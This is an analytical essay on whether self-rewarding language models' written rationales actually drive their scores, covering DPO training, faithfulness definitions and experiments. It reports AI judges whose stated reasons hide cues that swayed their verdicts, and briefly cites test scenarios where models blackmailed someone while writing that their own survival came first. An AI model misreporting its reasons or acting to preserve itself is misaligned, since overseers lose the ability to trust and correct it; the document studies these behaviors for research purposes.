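# Whether a self-judging language model's stated reasons drive its preference rankings

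## How a self-judging model turns written reasons into preference data

A self-judging language model grades its own answers and is then trained on those grades. The machine learning literature mostly calls such models "self-rewarding". For each request, the model writes several answers and gives each one a short justification and a score. Training then makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring ones less likely. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), defines the approach as one in which the model improves using its own feedback, with no added rules and no outside model.

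Self-judging models appeal to developers partly because the usual way to shape a language model's behavior relies on people comparing answers, which is slow and expensive. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds that human judgment may limit how good the resulting model can get. The model's written justifications, or rationales, could also show what it is learning to prefer, but only if they are related to its scores. A model might score an answer on its length or tone while writing a rationale about relevance and clarity. Whether the rationales cause the scores or only accompany them is mostly a question for experiments, though the training procedure already limits how they could cause them.

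### Writing and judging, one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. That token joins the text and the computation starts over. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, describe this as a chain of states, where the state before token $a_t$ consists of the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is then a product:

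$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Because the sampling rule involves chance, the same prompt can yield different text on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how different.

To judge an answer, a language model is given a prompt containing the question, the answer and grading instructions. It writes its assessment as ordinary text, and a few lines of code extract the score. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, lists known weaknesses of such judges, including a tendency to favor models similar to themselves, which could also bias a model that judges its own answers.

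For rationales, the order of writing matters a great deal. Once the model has written a rationale, those words are among the inputs from which it computes the score. An explanation that comes after the score arrives too late to have affected it. Some judges do work that way round: the judge prompt in *RLAR* (2026), a system for supplying rewards during training, has the score first and the explanation second. Putting the rationale first makes influence possible, and no more than that. The question and the answer are still in the input when the model computes the score, so the model can compute the score from them directly and pass over its own paragraph. (A rationale drives a score if changing its content, while the answer stays the same, would change the score.)

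### The original procedure

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, published the method in January 2024. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model Meta released in 2023, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers to requests and 1,630 worked examples of judging. They then trained it in a loop. In the main experiments, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.7, and then judged each answer separately.

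The judging prompt contains an additive five-point rubric. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, direct, well organized and written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for being expert and closely tailored to the question. The next instruction is "Briefly justify your total score, up to 100 words", followed by an instruction to finish with "Score:" and the total.

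The wording "justify your total score" is slightly odd because the model has not yet written a total, so it reads as a request to defend a number rather than work one out. The last line of the same prompt, about how "we'll systematically attribute points" under the criteria, reads more like a request to work out the total.

Yuan and colleagues also tried an older prompt that describes a whole answer for each of the five scores, as in a multiple-choice question. With the same model judging, its rankings of answer pairs matched people's choices 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt and 26.6% with the older one. They think that additive points let the model break the problem into parts. Both prompts call for brief written reasoning before the score, so the presence of a rationale cannot explain the gap. The additive rubric may have made the rationales more useful, or it may have made the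 score easier to compute without them.

Scores vary from one sampling run to the next, so the model judges each answer three times and the procedure averages the results. The answer with the highest average becomes the winner of a preference pair and the answer with the lowest becomes the loser. If the two averages are equal, the procedure discards the pair. Suppose the four answers to some prompt receive these scores:

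| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| Second | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| Third | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| Fourth | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |

The first answer wins, the fourth loses, and the second and third play no part in training. If the fourth answer's last evaluation had ended in a 5 instead of a 3, its average would have risen to 4.00 and the second answer would have become the loser. Changing one evaluation out of twelve would therefore have changed which answer the model learns to avoid. Each evaluation is a paragraph followed by a score, so if the paragraph determined the score, one rationale would have decided a training pair.

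The scores in the example are deliberately close together. Yuan and colleagues saw many answers receive a 4 while they were preparing their judging examples, and when scores cluster, a stray evaluation can easily reorder them. The three scores for one answer differ by chance, since the prompt and the answer are identical each time, but the differences don't show whether that chance variation arose in the wording of the rationale or in the final draw of the digit.

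### From a pair to a changed model

The pair then goes into direct preference optimization, or DPO, a training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The established approach had been to train a separate reward model on human comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on triples of a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, give the loss that training tries to minimize. For a single pair it comes to:

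$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l]\big), \qquad \rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \quad \rho_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of the round. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1 by Yuan and colleagues. Each fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. At first both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (0.693 + 0.693) \approx 0.139$. This raises $\sigma$ only to about 0.535, so training still pushes strongly to separate the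 two answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* that each update raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a stronger push on pairs that the model does not yet separate well.

Yuan and colleagues built 3,964 such pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second, training a new model each time.

### What becomes of the reasons

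The loss contains a prompt and two answers. It leaves out the rationales and uses the scores only to label one answer the winner, so a pair with average scores of 4.33 and 3.33 counts the same as a pair with 5 and 1. A rationale, however perceptive, can therefore affect the next model only by moving a score far enough to change which answers end up in the pair.

The preference for the first answer over the fourth also has no stated reason. The model wrote three rationales about each answer, without the other answer in view. A reader could piece together a comparison from the six paragraphs, but the model never wrote one. The ranking comes from comparing average scores. Averaging makes the problem worse, because the model wrote each rationale for a single score and none for a mean such as 4.33. Even if every rationale drove its own score, the rationales would explain the scores, and the ranking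 would follow from those scores by arithmetic.

The model is trained directly on rationales once, before the loop starts, using 1,630 examples of judging. These came from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people had ranked several answers to the same prompt. The dataset has no written justifications, so Yuan and colleagues had the model write them. They gave the judging prompt to the version fine-tuned only on human-written answers and kept its output if the order of its scores agreed with the human ranking. They also removed some of the examples with the most common score to make the set less lopsided.

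This filter selects rationales only by whether their scores are right, so it can keep a vague or mistaken rationale and discard a careful one. Sound reasons may lead to right scores more often, in which case the filter indirectly favors them. But a rationale that the model made up to fit a score it had already reached would pass just as easily as one that led to the score. This is a mild case of outcome-only training, which rewards a judge for the right verdict whatever reasons it gives.

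The judging examples still helped. When Yuan and colleagues left them out, the model often failed to follow the scoring format, and its scores tended to converge on 4. Discarding the many ties left 541 pairs in the first round. The examples' demonstrated effect was to make the model produce usable, spread-out scores that ranked responses in the same order as humans did.

After that stage, the original method never trains on judgments again. The model's judging still changes, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the judgments. Its agreement with human orderings rose from 78.7% before the first round of DPO to 80.4% after it and 81.7% after the second, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a general improvement in following instructions. Changes in the rationales in later rounds are therefore a by-product of training on answers.

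It is also uncertain how much of the judge's preference reaches the answers. A model trained with DPO has an implicit preference, which can be calculated from the two fractions in the loss. Zhou and colleagues compared that preference with the same model's verdicts as a judge, over three rounds of the original method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, even for pairs from the round just finished. They suggest that the judge had changed in the meantime and no longer agreed with its predecessor's labels. This is only one small model, but in its case a rationale from the current judge would be a poor guide to what the last round of training had instilled.

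### Later versions of the loop

Several successors still have the model write its reasons before its score. Wang and colleagues reuse the original judging prompt almost word for word, but their judging examples come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They kept an example if GPT-4o's scores matched the order of the existing human ratings. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) keeps the same order but also trains on the model's comparisons of its own judgments. The model judges each answer eleven times, then compares pairs of judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. In the first two of four rounds, whole judgments, including both rationale and score, become winners and losers for DPO, so the text of a rationale directly shapes training. However, the model picks judgments for their accuracy under the rubric, and a persuasive rationale could meet that standard without having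 influenced its score.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model compare two candidate steps in a mathematical solution and explain its choice, so here the stated reason is about a comparison. The step with the most wins and the step with the fewest form the preference pair. OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations for the initial judging examples, which were again filtered by their verdicts. An example was kept only if its verdict matched that of a separate scoring model and stayed the same when the order of the two steps was swapped.

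Other versions have dropped the reasons. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the initial model to write a single token, True or False, for each criterion in a rubric. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran the loop with a correctness prompt that permits only YES or NO and forbids explanation. Their safety prompts put the conclusion on the last line, which allows reasons but doesn't require them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, involves no written judgment at all. It keeps the name "LLM-as-a-Judge", but the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer.

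Zhou and colleagues dropped the rationale to avoid generating text during training. Their judge outputs only a marker for the better of two answers, and they average its preference over two prompts and both orders of presentation. The resulting models beat the original method, which used written rationales, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. The gain cannot be credited to the missing rationales, because they also added a penalty for inconsistency and trained only on pairs where the judge and the implicit preference agreed. But the model evidently produced workable preference data without writing reasons.

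## What it means for a written reason to drive a score

A model that can rank answers without writing reasons can also write reasons and not use them. Researchers usually raise this worry by asking whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that it correctly represents what produced the score. In practice, "faithful" covers at least three questions, and a rationale can do well on two and badly on another.

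### Dependence, disclosure and quality

Dependence is whether the score would change if the rationale's content changed. Disclosure is whether the rationale mentions everything that affected the score. Quality is whether the stated reasons are good reasons for that score.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The answer is a single line recommending bleach, which ruins wool, and a judge gives it 2 out of 5. The judge could have arrived at that 2 in several ways:

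| What fails | What the judge writes | What moved the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Bleach damages wool. | The bleach, which the model picked up directly from the answer. With a paragraph of praise in place of the rationale, the score would still be 2. |
| Disclosure | Bleach damages wool. | That sentence, without which the score would be 3, and also the answer's shortness, which cost another point. |
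| Quality | The answer has no friendly greeting. | That sentence alone. Without it the score would be 5. |

The judge that penalizes the missing greeting states this in its written reason, so a reader can see exactly why the score is low and that the judge is unsuitable.

Published definitions differ in what they require. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a model's written reasoning: changing a step should change the conclusion, the conclusion should rest on the steps rather than a hidden factor, the steps should disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They call the conditions jointly necessary but also write that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. The greeting example supports leaving soundness out, because its rationale accurately describes bad judging.

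*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), a study of judges of summaries, uses an opposite definition, under which a rationale is faithful if, once the texts are known, adding it leaves the probabilities of the possible rankings unchanged. The definition is meant to exclude rationales that bring in something besides the evidence, which is a reasonable aim. But a judge that relies on its own rationales fails this condition, while one that ignores them meets it. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about a judge and still disagree about whether its rationales are faithful.

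Measurements also show that a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't disclose what influenced it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) collected reasoning that models had written after seeing a hint but that never mentioned the hint. When they placed that reasoning under the same question without the hint, the hinted answer still became more likely, so the reasoning was carrying some of the hint's influence.

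Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) report in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that when hints changed its answers, Qwen3-8B acknowledged them 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yet when they blocked the answer's access to the written reasoning, Qwen's answers shifted less than the other model's. They conclude that this measure is unreliable, and a different measure, based on gradients, ranked the models as they expected. They may be right about the measure, but they also describe disclosing a hint and depending on the written reasoning as logically independent, so a model that discloses more does not necessarily depend more on its reasoning.

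Quality is the easiest of these properties to measure because measuring it requires no knowledge of causes. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), an evaluator sees a question, two answers and a judge's rationale, and marks whether the rationale identifies a specific, substantive difference between the answers. A generic remark that one answer is "more complete" gets a zero. A rationale that the judge made up after choosing would still pass if it named such a difference.

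Whether an answer is correct is also a poor guide to whether the stated reasoning produced it. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled over 1,000 pieces of model reasoning. They judged the reasoning unfaithful behind 185 of 790 correct answers and faithful behind 189 of 393 wrong ones. The experts couldn't observe what had caused each answer, so their labels are informed guesses based on signs in the text, such as skipped steps.

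A rationale drives a score when the score depends on it. The other properties matter for deciding how much to trust a judge, but they can't establish that its reasons affected the score.

### Two routes from an answer to its score

Given a prompt $x$ containing the question, the answer and the rubric, the judge produces a rationale $r$ and a score $s$. The answer can affect the score directly or through the rationale. Jia and colleagues draw the same two routes in a diagram of reasoning in general and call the direct one a shortcut.

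A judge that writes its reasons first produces a rationale, with some element of chance, and then a score. So

$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(s \mid x, r)$$

The sum runs over every rationale the model might write. Each term multiplies the probability of that rationale by the probability of the score given that rationale. The rationale drives the score only if $P(s \mid x, r)$ changes with $r$. If $P(s \mid x, r)$ is the same for every $r$, it factors out of the sum, the remaining probabilities add up to 1, and the rationale disappears from the formula. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) says that in this case the answer is statistically independent of the reasoning, given the question.

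Suppose the judge in the wine example notes the bleach problem in 30% of runs. It gives a 4 with probability 0.2 when it notes the problem and 0.9 when it doesn't, so the overall chance of a 4 is $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.69$. Another judge might write the same mix of rationales but give a 4 with probability 0.69 whatever it had written. Only the first judge's score depends on what it wrote, but both give a 4 equally often, so we can't tell them apart from their scores alone.

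Even if $P(s \mid x, r)$ changes with $r$, the rationale's content may not be the cause. A judge might give higher scores after longer or more cheerful paragraphs. One way to check is to reword the rationale without changing its claims. If the score still changes, the judge is responding to style.

### Swapping the rationales

An experimenter can separate the two routes by giving each answer the other's rationale and letting the model fill in the score. Suppose the average scores over many runs come out like this:

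| | With A's rationale | With B's rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Answer B | 4.2 | 3.0 |

With their own rationales, A scores 4.6 and B scores 3.0, a gap of 1.6. Changing only the rationale, along each row, changes the score by 1.2, while changing only the answer, down each column, changes it by 0.4. The rationale therefore accounts for 1.2 of the gap, and the answer's direct effect for the other 0.4.

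Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, used this design on question answering. They paired each question with a slightly altered one, had a model reason about both, and then combined each question in the pair with each of the two pieces of reasoning. The relative effect of the reasoning and the question depended heavily on the task. For GPT-4, changing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, while changing the question lowered it by 22. On grade-school arithmetic, the drops were 21 and 30 points. A judge might likewise rely on its rationale when scoring some kinds of answer and bypass it for others.

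In the table, the rationale has the same effect on both answers, which is unusual. Suppose instead that B scored only 3.4 with A's rationale, perhaps because praise has little effect on the score unless the answer deserves it. Then switching from B's rationale to A's adds 1.2 to A's score but only 0.4 to B's. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Going from B to A has an indirect effect of 0.4, and going back from A to B, with A's rationale kept in place, has a direct effect of −1.2, so the total effect is still 1.6. But the rationale now accounts for a quarter of the gap when tested on B and three-quarters when tested on A, so an experimenter should report both.

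A self-judging model's training depends on which answer wins, not on the size of the gap. In the original table, the rationales account for most of the gap, but A would still win by 0.4 if both answers had the same rationale. Swapping the rationales would make B win by 4.2 to 3.4.

A serious weakness of the swap is that a transplanted rationale may describe text that isn't there. One of Paul and colleagues' questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, but the swapped-in reasoning is about Neptune. Similarly, a judge scoring A may have to continue a paragraph about a wrong date when A contains no dates. If the score doesn't change, the judge may have ignored an obvious mismatch, and it might still respond to a rationale that fitted A.

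Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, inserted sentences into models' reasoning in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from another model or run generally had small effects on the final decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. Their models were choosing actions rather than grading answers, but a swap test on a judge could easily understate the rationale's influence for the same reason.

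### Why the order matters

When the score comes first, the model draws the score from $P(s \mid x)$ and then the explanation from $P(r \mid x, s)$. The explanation can't affect a score that is already written, so dependence fails, but disclosure and quality could still hold. The model may have detected the bleach before computing the score, and the later explanation may report this correctly. If a response contains several scores, an explanation of the first score that comes before the second could influence the second.

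Putting the reasons first restores the factor $P(s \mid x, r)$, which may or may not vary with $r$. *LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) compared the two orders on 25 sets of flawed dialogues, rated from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). A June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 with reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. With no reasons, its average was 3.13. But a November 2023 version averaged 7.54 with reasons first and 7.69 with the score first, so the order made hardly any difference. The older model's higher scores with reasons first don't show that each rationale determined its own score, because writing any criticism at all might have raised all its scores.

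Asking for reasons first can also make the results worse. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), an essay-grading model scored more accurately and wrote higher-rated rationales when it gave the score first. The rationales were rated partly on how correctly they justified the score, which is presumably easier when the score has already been written. The higher-rated rationales therefore came after the scores and couldn't have influenced them.

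### Judges that deliberate before they explain

Reasoning models first write a long draft, often hidden from the user, and then a short response. A reasoning model acting as a judge may reach a verdict in the draft, then give a brief justification and a score in the response. In that case, the user sees the reasons before the score, but the model wrote them after reaching a verdict.

Let $d$ be the draft. The score's probability is now $P(s \mid x, d, r)$, and the justification $r$ matters only if this probability changes with $r while $d$ stays the same. If the draft ends with "so I'd give this a 4", changing $r$ may have little effect on the score. The justification would then be a summary written after the model had settled on a score, even though the draft might contain many reasons that drove that score.

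The late explanation can still change the answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, gave six open models drafts to continue from and compared the answer each model gave immediately with the one it gave after writing a fresh explanation. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the two answers differed 29% to 51% of the time in five of the models and 16% in the sixth, QwQ-32B. On simpler factual questions, they differed 5% to 22% of the time.

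These figures probably overstate how often a short justification changes a judge's verdict. Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion of every draft, so the models had good grounds to depart from it. A judge working from its own unaltered draft would have fewer. Still, anyone who claims that "the reasons" drove a reasoning model's score needs to specify whether they mean the draft or the paragraph that users see.

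### What repeated sampling can show

An experimenter can avoid transplants by having the judge score one answer a few hundred times and checking whether different rationales go with different scores. With human graders, such a correlation would prove little, because a grader in a bad mood might write harsher comments and also give lower marks without the comments affecting the marks. But an ordinary language model arguably has nothing that corresponds to the mood, in which case the correlation is the causal effect.

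The argument is a good one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe language models as "stateless", with no memory beyond the text. In their causal model, each token depends on the text so far and on a random number that is independent of the others. *Heads or Tails* (2025) contains essentially the same equation. The network's internal activations don't add a hidden factor, because the same text produces the same activations. So if the prompt is the same in two runs, the rationale is the only thing that can differ between them when the model computes the score's probabilities. In symbols,

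$$P(s \mid x, \text{do}(r)) = P(s \mid x, r)$$

where $\text{do}(r)$ means that someone typed the rationale in instead of waiting for the model to write it.

Jia and colleagues write that a score's dependence on the written reasoning "cannot be read off transcripts alone", because establishing it requires deliberately changing the reasoning. This is true when each question has only one transcript, since differences between the questions could explain any pattern, but it is too strong for many transcripts of a single prompt, where sampling has already varied the reasoning at random. The same argument applies when a model judges its own answer, because the judging prompt contains the answer's text but no record of how the model wrote it.

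The argument fails for reasoning models with hidden drafts. The draft is part of the text, and it influences both the visible justification and the score, much as mood does for the human grader. An experimenter who can't see the draft or hold it fixed can show only that the justification and the score are correlated.

Another limit is that the equation applies only to whole rationales. Suppose rationales that mention an error tend to come with lower scores. They may also tend to begin with "Unfortunately", which could cause both the mention and the low score. To isolate the effect of one sentence, the experimenter has to keep everything before it and resample from there. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B as it decided whether to interview job candidates. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, resampled from every sentence, and measured how the chance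 of a "yes" changed once each sentence was in place. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified strongly favored a "no". A study of a self-judging model would need close to this much sampling, far more than the three evaluations per answer in the original procedure.

Macar and colleagues also had to choose cases where the model's decisions varied. Sampling can only compare rationales that the model writes, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes that resampled sentences often repeat the content of the original. If a judge writes the same criticism 500 times and gives a score of 2 each time, the samples can't show whether the criticism affected the score.

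Sampling also doesn't establish what would have happened in one particular run. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that names blue as its favorite color and adds that it is the color of the sea. Changing "blue" to "purple" and continuing with new random numbers shows what tends to follow "purple". To find out what the same run would have produced, we have to reuse its random numbers, and the result then depends on how the sampler turns them into tokens. The difference matters when a single evaluation decides a training pair.

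Within its limits, sampling can answer a question left over from the original procedure, which is where the chance variation between scores comes from. The variance of the scores splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(s \mid x) = \text{Var}_r\big(E[s \mid x, r]\big) + E_r\big[\text{Var}(s \mid x, r)\big]$$

The first term of the sum is variation between rationales, and the second is variation in the score drawn after a rationale is complete. Drawing the score several times for each rationale would measure both. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges wrote their reasoning and then chose among four verdicts. Across 279 responses, the probability of the verdict they gave never fell below 0.99998. Almost all variation between runs of such a judge must come from differences in its rationales.

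### How much of the rationale does the work

That near-certainty arises simply because the judges had already stated a verdict in their prose, and the last step copied it. A rationale that contains "this deserves a 4" passes any test of whether the score depends on it, since changing the 4 to a 2 would change the score, even though the surrounding sentences might have no effect on it.

A judge can also commit to a score at the start of its written reason. If it opens with "This is an excellent answer", a high score may already be nearly certain, and the next eighty words about clarity and relevance may only elaborate. Yu and colleagues test for this by cutting reasoning off at successive points and checking how likely the model's final answer already is. They trained a small Qwen model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only correct answers. After training, cutting the reasoning short made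 little difference on 18 of the tasks, and they conclude that on tasks like these the model's answer was in effect fixed before it started to reason.

Cutting a rationale short may not show how the score would respond to a different rationale. After "This is an excellent answer", the model may assign a high probability to a 5 because praise usually follows, but the score might still drop if the next sentence pointed out a dangerous mistake. A stricter test would keep the opening and replace the rest with criticism that fits the answer, preferably criticism the judge itself wrote in another run. Barez and colleagues suggest a similar check for single claims, in which a statement is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation doesn't change the conclusion.

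Even a prominent reason can have little effect on what a model does. In the blackmail scenarios, models sometimes wrote that their own survival took precedence over other ethical considerations, which reads like a motive. Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning until no such statements remained, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

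## Experiments that plant an irrelevant cue and check whether the judge admits it

A judge's rationale can include reasons that had no effect on the score and omit factors that did. Researchers look for omissions by planting a cue, a detail irrelevant to quality, such as a line about who wrote an answer. They keep the answers fixed, vary the cue and record whether the verdict changes. If it does, they check whether the judge's stated reasons mention the cue. The experimenter then knows at least one thing that affected the verdict, which nobody knows for certain in an ordinary judgment.

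The design comes from research on question answering. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased models toward particular answers and found that the models' step-by-step explanations justified those answers without mentioning the source of the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues compared models' responses to the same questions with and without a hint about the answer in the prompt. The models often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning.

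### Labels for date, author and education

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied the design to six judges. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. They added made-up labels to each pair, for example dating one response to 2025 and the other to 1950. The judge then compared the same pair with the labels swapped. The labels covered the date, the kind of author (human, expert, language model or unknown) and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

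They report a verdict shift rate and a cue acknowledgment rate. They define the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap, but their tables give a net figure, which is how much more often the judge picks the first answer under one arrangement of labels than under the other. If 40 of 100 verdicts flip toward the newer answer and 10 flip toward the older one, the reported shift is 30 points, even though 50 verdicts changed. The acknowledgment rate is the share of all reasons that mention the label.

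The results for dates were:

| Judge | Shift toward "2025", stories | Reasons naming the date, stories | Reasons naming the date, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 points | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% | 0% |

These six judges came out between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and mid-2025, so all are well behind current models.

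An acknowledgment rate of zero counts more heavily against some of these judges than others, because there is no influence to acknowledge when the label made no difference. When a verdict flips with the labels, at most one of the two verdicts can match what the judge would have chosen without labels. A shift of 71 points therefore means that the dates changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 200 verdicts on stories, so at least 36% of its reasons would have mentioned the date if they had disclosed every such influence. The same calculation gives 4.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, not far from the 1% observed.

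Qwen3-235B mentioned the date much more often on ELI5, in 57% of its reasons, yet its verdicts still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning the cue didn't remove the bias. A mention also doesn't prove that the cue mattered. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5, with a net shift of only 3 points, although flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Education had the largest effect of all on Qwen3's verdicts about stories, shifting them by 74 points, and 13% of its reasons mentioned it. Gender labels shifted no judge's verdicts by more than 6 points, and no reason mentioned them.

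Averaged over all cues and judges, judges named the cue in their reasons 10% of the time on ELI5 and 2% of the time on stories, even though the shifts were larger on stories. This is possibly because a date or a degree can pass for a legitimate reason when the question is factual. An explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, but it's harder to defend marking down a story for its age. Consistent with this, judges in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) openly favored answers with citations, even when the citations were fake. The cue may therefore not have been entirely irrelevant on ELI5.

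*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with date and source labels and found that none of the models' stated reasons mentioned a label. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. For stories, the figures were 77% and 61%. Since GPT-4o favored the first story even when it had the older date, position may also have influenced its choices, unless the first stories happened to be better.

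Both studies used the same output template, which required the judge to return its choice in one field and then a brief reason in the next. A judge that follows this format has already chosen when it starts its explanation, so the explanation can't influence the choice. The missing acknowledgments are therefore failures to disclose the cue after the choice was made. They don't show what happens when the rationale comes before the score, as it does in the original self-rewarding procedure.

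### Misleading labels and locked evidence

Tapwal and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as judges of summaries. In most of their experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties, so the judges had little basis for a preference besides the labels.

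The judges worked under five conditions. In the blind condition they saw no labels. In the truth condition, labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older summarizing software. The flip condition swapped those labels, and the placebo condition used credible but uninformative badges. In the reveal-after condition, the judge gave a verdict with swapped labels and then saw the correct ones. (When one model had written both summaries, the "true" labels were of course wrong about one of them.)

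Labels had large effects, though not always the expected ones. Without labels, Mistral-7B preferred one summary 550 times out of 1,000 and the other 450 times. It preferred the former all 1,000 times with true labels and all 1,000 times with flipped labels. Zephyr-7B did the same. These two judges can't have been following the content of the labels. Perhaps the presence of any label pushed them toward a default. But when the labels changed after a first verdict, Mistral reversed it 76% of the time and Zephyr 82% of the time, so they may have been reacting to the correction itself.

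Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated a distance:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, so identical explanations score 0 and opposite ones score 1. The average distance between explanations with and without labels was 0.75 to 0.81. If changing a label substantially changes the explanation but not the verdict, the explanation is probably a poor record of what determined the verdict. But these distances are too doubtful to rely on. A distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, meaning that the vectors point in largely opposite directions, which would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict about the same summaries. The same paper's tests with padded text gave distances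 of only 0.08 to 0.28.

The prompt templates again limit what can be concluded. The baseline prompt asks for a verdict and then an explanation. A second prompt, which Tapwal and colleagues call structured chain of thought, is meant to make the judge consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. But its printed output format also starts with the verdict and has no place for notes. If the judges followed it literally, any reasoning about the criteria came after the choice.

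The proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge gather evidence before giving a verdict. The judge writes notes on each criterion and supports every note with a quotation from the document or the summaries. The notes are then locked, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The total decides the verdict. With this method, correcting the labels changed 5% to 22% of verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% for the baseline.

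Much of that stability came from ties, which Proof-Before-Preference judges declared in 82% to 94% of blind comparisons and baseline judges never declared. A tie was usually the right answer, so this is an improvement, but it doesn't show that locked notes would keep a judge steady when one answer is better. The improvement would also be of limited use for a self-judging model, since the original procedure discards ties. The judge can still see the summaries and their labels while it scores, so they may influence the score directly despite the instruction to use only the notes.

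### Testing the definition behind the experiment

Equation (1) in the paper by Tapwal and colleagues is the definition mentioned earlier, under which a judge that relies on its own rationales counts as unfaithful. With $v$ for the verdict, $x$ for the texts and $r$ for the explanation, it reads:

$$P(v \mid x, r) = P(v \mid x)$$

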